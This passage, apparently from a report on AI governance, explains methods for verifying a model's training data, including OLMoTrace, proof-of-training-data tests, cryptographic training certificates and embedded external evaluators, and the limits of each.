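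For answers that come from the weights, a tool can search the training data afterwards. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built one, *OLMoTrace*, for Ai2's open-data OLMo models. For the largest of these models, it searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. It finds passages in the model's answer that appear word for word in the training data, keeps the longest and most unusual ones, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by relevance.

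To make this fast, the researchers sorted every position in the training data alphabetically by the text that follows it. The tool can then look up a phrase much as a reader looks up a word in a dictionary. It takes 4.5 seconds on an average answer of about 450 tokens.

In one example, an OLMo model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair. The tool found the same words in the training data and linked to the original web page. In another, the tool found that the post-training data contained a step from the model's solution to a competition mathematics problem. A reader can use the Space Needle page to check the date, but can check the mathematical step without finding its source.

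The tool works only for someone who has all the training data. A developer could run it on a private archive and show an overseer only the matching passages, but the overseer would have to trust that the search covered everything. Liu, Blanton and colleagues also warn that a match doesn't show that the document caused or supports the answer.

The search can also miss the true source if the wording has changed. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code in which the researchers had renamed variables and functions. For passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 percentage points lower than a rival tool at ranking the true source near the top. A fact that a model learned from a translated or reworded document would probably be hard to trace for the same reason.

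### Proofs of what data a developer used

An overseer may also want evidence that a developer has described its training data truthfully. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) uses the term "proof of training data" for a method of providing this evidence. The developer gives the verifier the data, the code and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The verifier could rerun all the training, but a government that did this for every model would have to spend as much on computing as all the developers combined.

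A cheaper test uses the fact that models briefly overfit to text they have just been trained on. For a passage d and a checkpoint W, the measure is

M(d, W) = average loss on unseen text − loss on d.

If unseen text has an average loss of 3.0 and the passage has a loss of 2.6, M is 0.4. In experiments with GPT-2 and other small models, M was highest on average at the checkpoint saved just after the model trained on the passage, and then fell. If the passages that a developer lists for one stretch of training show no such rise, the developer may have trained on something else.

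The verifier also reruns a few suspicious stretches of training. The developer must fix the random seed and data order in advance, which makes it harder to construct false data that would produce the same weights. These tests can add as little as 1.3% to the cost of training.

Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their tests will almost certainly miss a change to only a few data points, so a single secret memo could go undetected. The method also doesn't work when the data aren't fully known before training, as in reinforcement learning, according to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024). It also requires the developer to hand over its data, so it can't help an overseer who isn't allowed to see that data.

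Some later methods try to keep the data secret. *ZKPROV* (2025) describes a cryptographic proof linking a model's response to an authorised dataset without revealing the dataset. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, September 2026) introduced a certificate that records short mathematical fingerprints of the data and the weights at every training step. The system also replays randomly chosen steps to check that the recorded changes are genuine.

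Random replays are good at catching widespread cheating. If the system replays 1% of steps, a developer who falsifies 500 steps has a 0.7% chance of avoiding every replay, compared with 99% for a developer who falsifies only one. The fingerprints are meant to make small changes harder to hide, because a change would have to alter many weights to go undetected.

Liu and Sharma tested the system on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. On the largest run, it increased training time by up to 19% and memory use by up to 11%. The practical version also assumes that the developer can't tamper with a disguised program that signs the records.

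With such a certificate, someone who has a set of exam questions could check whether a developer trained on them. The certificate is less useful for discovering an unknown document, because the person checking must already have the text. For example, a regulator with a copy of an unpublished drug trial could check whether a model was trained on it, but could already read the result in the copy.

A valid certificate also doesn't show that the documents are true or that the model is good. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that a proof of correct computation can't detect skewed or poor-quality data. *Refereed Learning* (2025) likewise distinguishes checking that a particular learning algorithm ran from judging how well an opaque model performs. If the insurer's files contained a mistake, a developer could prove that it had trained on them, and its model could still repeat the mistake.

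### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders can also work inside the company and report what they find. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of employees. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with a set scope.

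It is unclear whether any of these evaluators can examine the training data. Employee-level access doesn't guarantee it, since a company may restrict what its own staff can see, as SpaceXAI does. OpenAI's evaluators may also have different access, depending on their agreements.

Even if evaluators could see everything, they would need computing power to search it. A corpus of 10 trillion tokens contains roughly 7.5 trillion words, and six people reading 250 words a minute, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need more than 40,000 years to finish it. With a search tool like OLMoTrace, though, they could look for the source of a particular answer, and with the insurer's files they could check the 7% figure on a random sample.

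Everyone else would have to rely on the evaluators' report. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions, while OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. A company might well treat a licensed archive as confidential, so the evaluators could confirm the figure but be unable to publish the records behind it.
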